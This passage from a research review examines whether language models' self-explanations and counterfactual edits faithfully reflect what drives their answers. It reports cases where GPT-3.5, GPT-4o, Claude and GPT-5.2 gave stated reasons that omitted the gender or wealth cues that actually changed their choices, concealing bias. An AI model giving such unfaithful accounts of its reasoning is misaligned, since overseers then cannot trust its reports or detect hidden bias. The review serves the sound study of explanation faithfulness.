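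Poor arithmetic could also cause errors. When the models had to choose the nearest of four houses, o3 and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time, and the other four were right 58–72% of the time. Poor arithmetic may therefore have limited the weaker models, but it can't explain o3's failures. Llama showed the same trade-off with 20 different wordings of each request and with three other distance measures.

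The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B writes before it answers suggests another cause. In 30 randomly chosen cases, the model compared the distances of several candidates but never considered how it would classify them. It relied on general facts about houses, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. Mayne and colleagues then told it to imagine receiving each changed house in a new conversation, predict its answer, and try at least five candidates. The model generally followed these steps, but validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and the excess distance also rose slightly. The researchers suggest that models have not learned to predict themselves because standard training never rewards them for it.

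These checks covered few cases, since the boundary test used one model on one task and the reasoning came from one model. The researchers also determined validity by looking up each model's first answers instead of resubmitting the changed inputs. This makes little difference at a temperature of 0, but o3 ran at 1, so some of its replies near the boundary might have had a different result on another run.

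An analyst can do the testing that the model leaves out, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they chose among rewritten film reviews.

### Does size help?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no clear one. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse that classification, and then classified the edited text. The texts were film reviews and sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply the other.

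Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. For the Qwen models, the averages over three kinds of prompt were:

| Parameters | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: flip rate | 12% | 26% | 74% | 80% | 89% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs: flip rate | 51% | 64% | 84% | 87% | 94% | 94% |

Most of the improvement with size occurs among the smallest models. Going from 32 to 72 billion parameters would have added 14 points at a rate of 12 points per doubling, but it added nothing. Mayne and colleagues tested no model smaller than 27 billion parameters, so their study largely missed the range in which size matters most. Llama is a partial exception. Its flip rate on sentence pairs rose from 63% at 8 billion parameters to 88% at 70 billion, but its rate on reviews stayed at about 90%.

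The tasks also differ in how much ordinary language helps. Nguyen and colleagues' test with swapped labels suggested that a model can often reverse the classification of a review by relying on the usual meaning of praise and criticism. It is harder to determine how much larger a house must be before the model predicts a price of $1.5 million, because ordinary language gives no clue to the threshold. Larger models may therefore do better on reviews mainly because they are better at reading and editing text.

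The two studies also measure minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compare the edited text with the original, and acknowledge that a smaller edit might exist. By their main measure, changing "terrible" to "brilliant" is about as small an edit as changing it to "decent", although the first may go far beyond what was needed. Mayne and colleagues could detect this because they knew the smallest change needed.

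Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three prompts. In the first, they gave the model the text and its label in a new conversation and asked for an edit. In the second, they asked for the edit in the same conversation as the original classification. In the third, they asked the model to list the words that had caused its decision and then change only those. The third prompt usually produced the smallest edits and the ones that best matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence.

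When Qwen 32B edited film reviews, listing the words first raised the share of edits that fell on marked evidence from 43% with the plain prompt to 60%, but lowered the flip rate from 92% to 82%. The explanations looked more reasonable to a human reader but described the model less accurately. For the three largest Qwen models, listing the words first gave the lowest flip rate of the three prompts on both kinds of text, but it often raised the flip rate for smaller models. Over all 20 combinations of model and task, the average flip rates were 62% for the plain prompt, 65% within the same conversation and 63% with the list.

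### Do the stated reasons mention what mattered?

An evaluator can also start by changing the input, then check whether the model's stated reasons mention whatever changed its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this by, for example, including a suggested answer in a multiple-choice question. They also asked ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, adding weak evidence about each that a biased model could cite to justify its choice. Some of the explanations concealed bias in this way.

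Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the test by inserting words. If an insertion changes the model's answer and the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, they count the explanation as unfaithful. In one example, the input described a man in a black suit, and the model had to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the statement might or might not be true. After they inserted "blue" before "suit", it answered that the statement was false, with the explanation "A man is not a tall person."

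Atanasova and colleagues tested models based on T5-base, a small language model, on three datasets. Their search found such an insertion for up to 37% of inputs in one dataset and up to 59% in another. A longer search would find more insertions, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. They also acknowledge that an insertion can make a model focus on a different part of the text, and the explanation might then correctly mention that part instead of the insertion.

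Their second test checks whether the stated reasons are sufficient. One model's explanation was that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it only the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the first implied the second.

A model could pass the insertion test by repeating its whole input in every explanation. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues proposed instead measuring how well the effect of each inserted word correlates with whether the explanation mentions that word. Repeating the whole input earns no credit on this measure because it doesn't distinguish important words from unimportant ones.

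Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, apply a similar idea to concepts instead of inserted words. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and personal traits. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

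Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with each one changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times.
3. For each concept, the researchers measure how far the distribution of answers moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason.
4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across concepts.

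Many questions contain only a few concepts, so they use a statistical model that shares information between questions to make the estimates less noisy.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One man asked for help with the measurements and the other checked the oven. The model had to say who was "generally incompetent", or that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited |
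|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined". The two GPT models gave the ambiguity of the question as their reason, but when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the models avoid judging people when a social group was mentioned, and that the explanations hid this.

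The scores are hard to interpret without the effects. GPT-3.5 scored highest, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth. Claude's score of 0.45 (90% interval −0.18 to 1.00) means little because all three concepts had the same tiny effect.

On 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical exams, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The intervals overlap widely, so this isn't strong evidence that GPT-3.5, the older model, was more faithful. One medical question was about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

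Like other methods that rely on rewrites, this one can fail when concepts are correlated, and Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rewrites were sometimes wrong.

Researchers have also tested the reasoning that models write before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves. It describes a test in which the evaluator changes the factors identified as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

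### Predicting what the model will do next

Tests that rely on planted hints or obvious errors become less informative as models improve, because better models fall for fewer of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They calculate

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

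If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The observers were five language models. The similar questions came from real tables and differed from the original in at most two features.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%. It rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models, which fits the levelling-off that Kalyvas and colleagues found. The models' written reasoning led to the same conclusions as their explanations.

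Some explanations made prediction worse. In 6–15% of cases for the models the researchers report in detail, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

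Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flagged a strange response, edited the prompt in several ways, and sampled new responses to each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

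The researchers then asked models whether particular edits would change their behaviour. Training on the results of past experiments made Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B substantially better at this, including on a source of prompts they hadn't trained on. But the trained models only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversation and had no special access to either model. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. On new cases, these explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

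Researchers disagree about whether models have useful knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Mayne, Kang and colleagues think they do, because a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. The two models predicted each model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that either had special knowledge of itself.

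In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide some contrary evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. The target explanations came from the model's behaviour before training. A second part of the training kept its behaviour close to the original, but it still shifted slightly, which made some targets out of date. In these cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without that second part, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

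The results could differ because Guo and colleagues used one kind of cue in each task, whereas the behaviours Karvonen and colleagues studied had many different causes. A model's explanation could also help observers even if the model has no access to its own internal workings. For example, a model that tends to favour older candidates may show that tendency in both its choices and its stated reasons, while another model that made the same choice might cite education. Researchers could help distinguish this effect from self-knowledge by training a second model on the past behaviour of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 and comparing its explanations with theirs.
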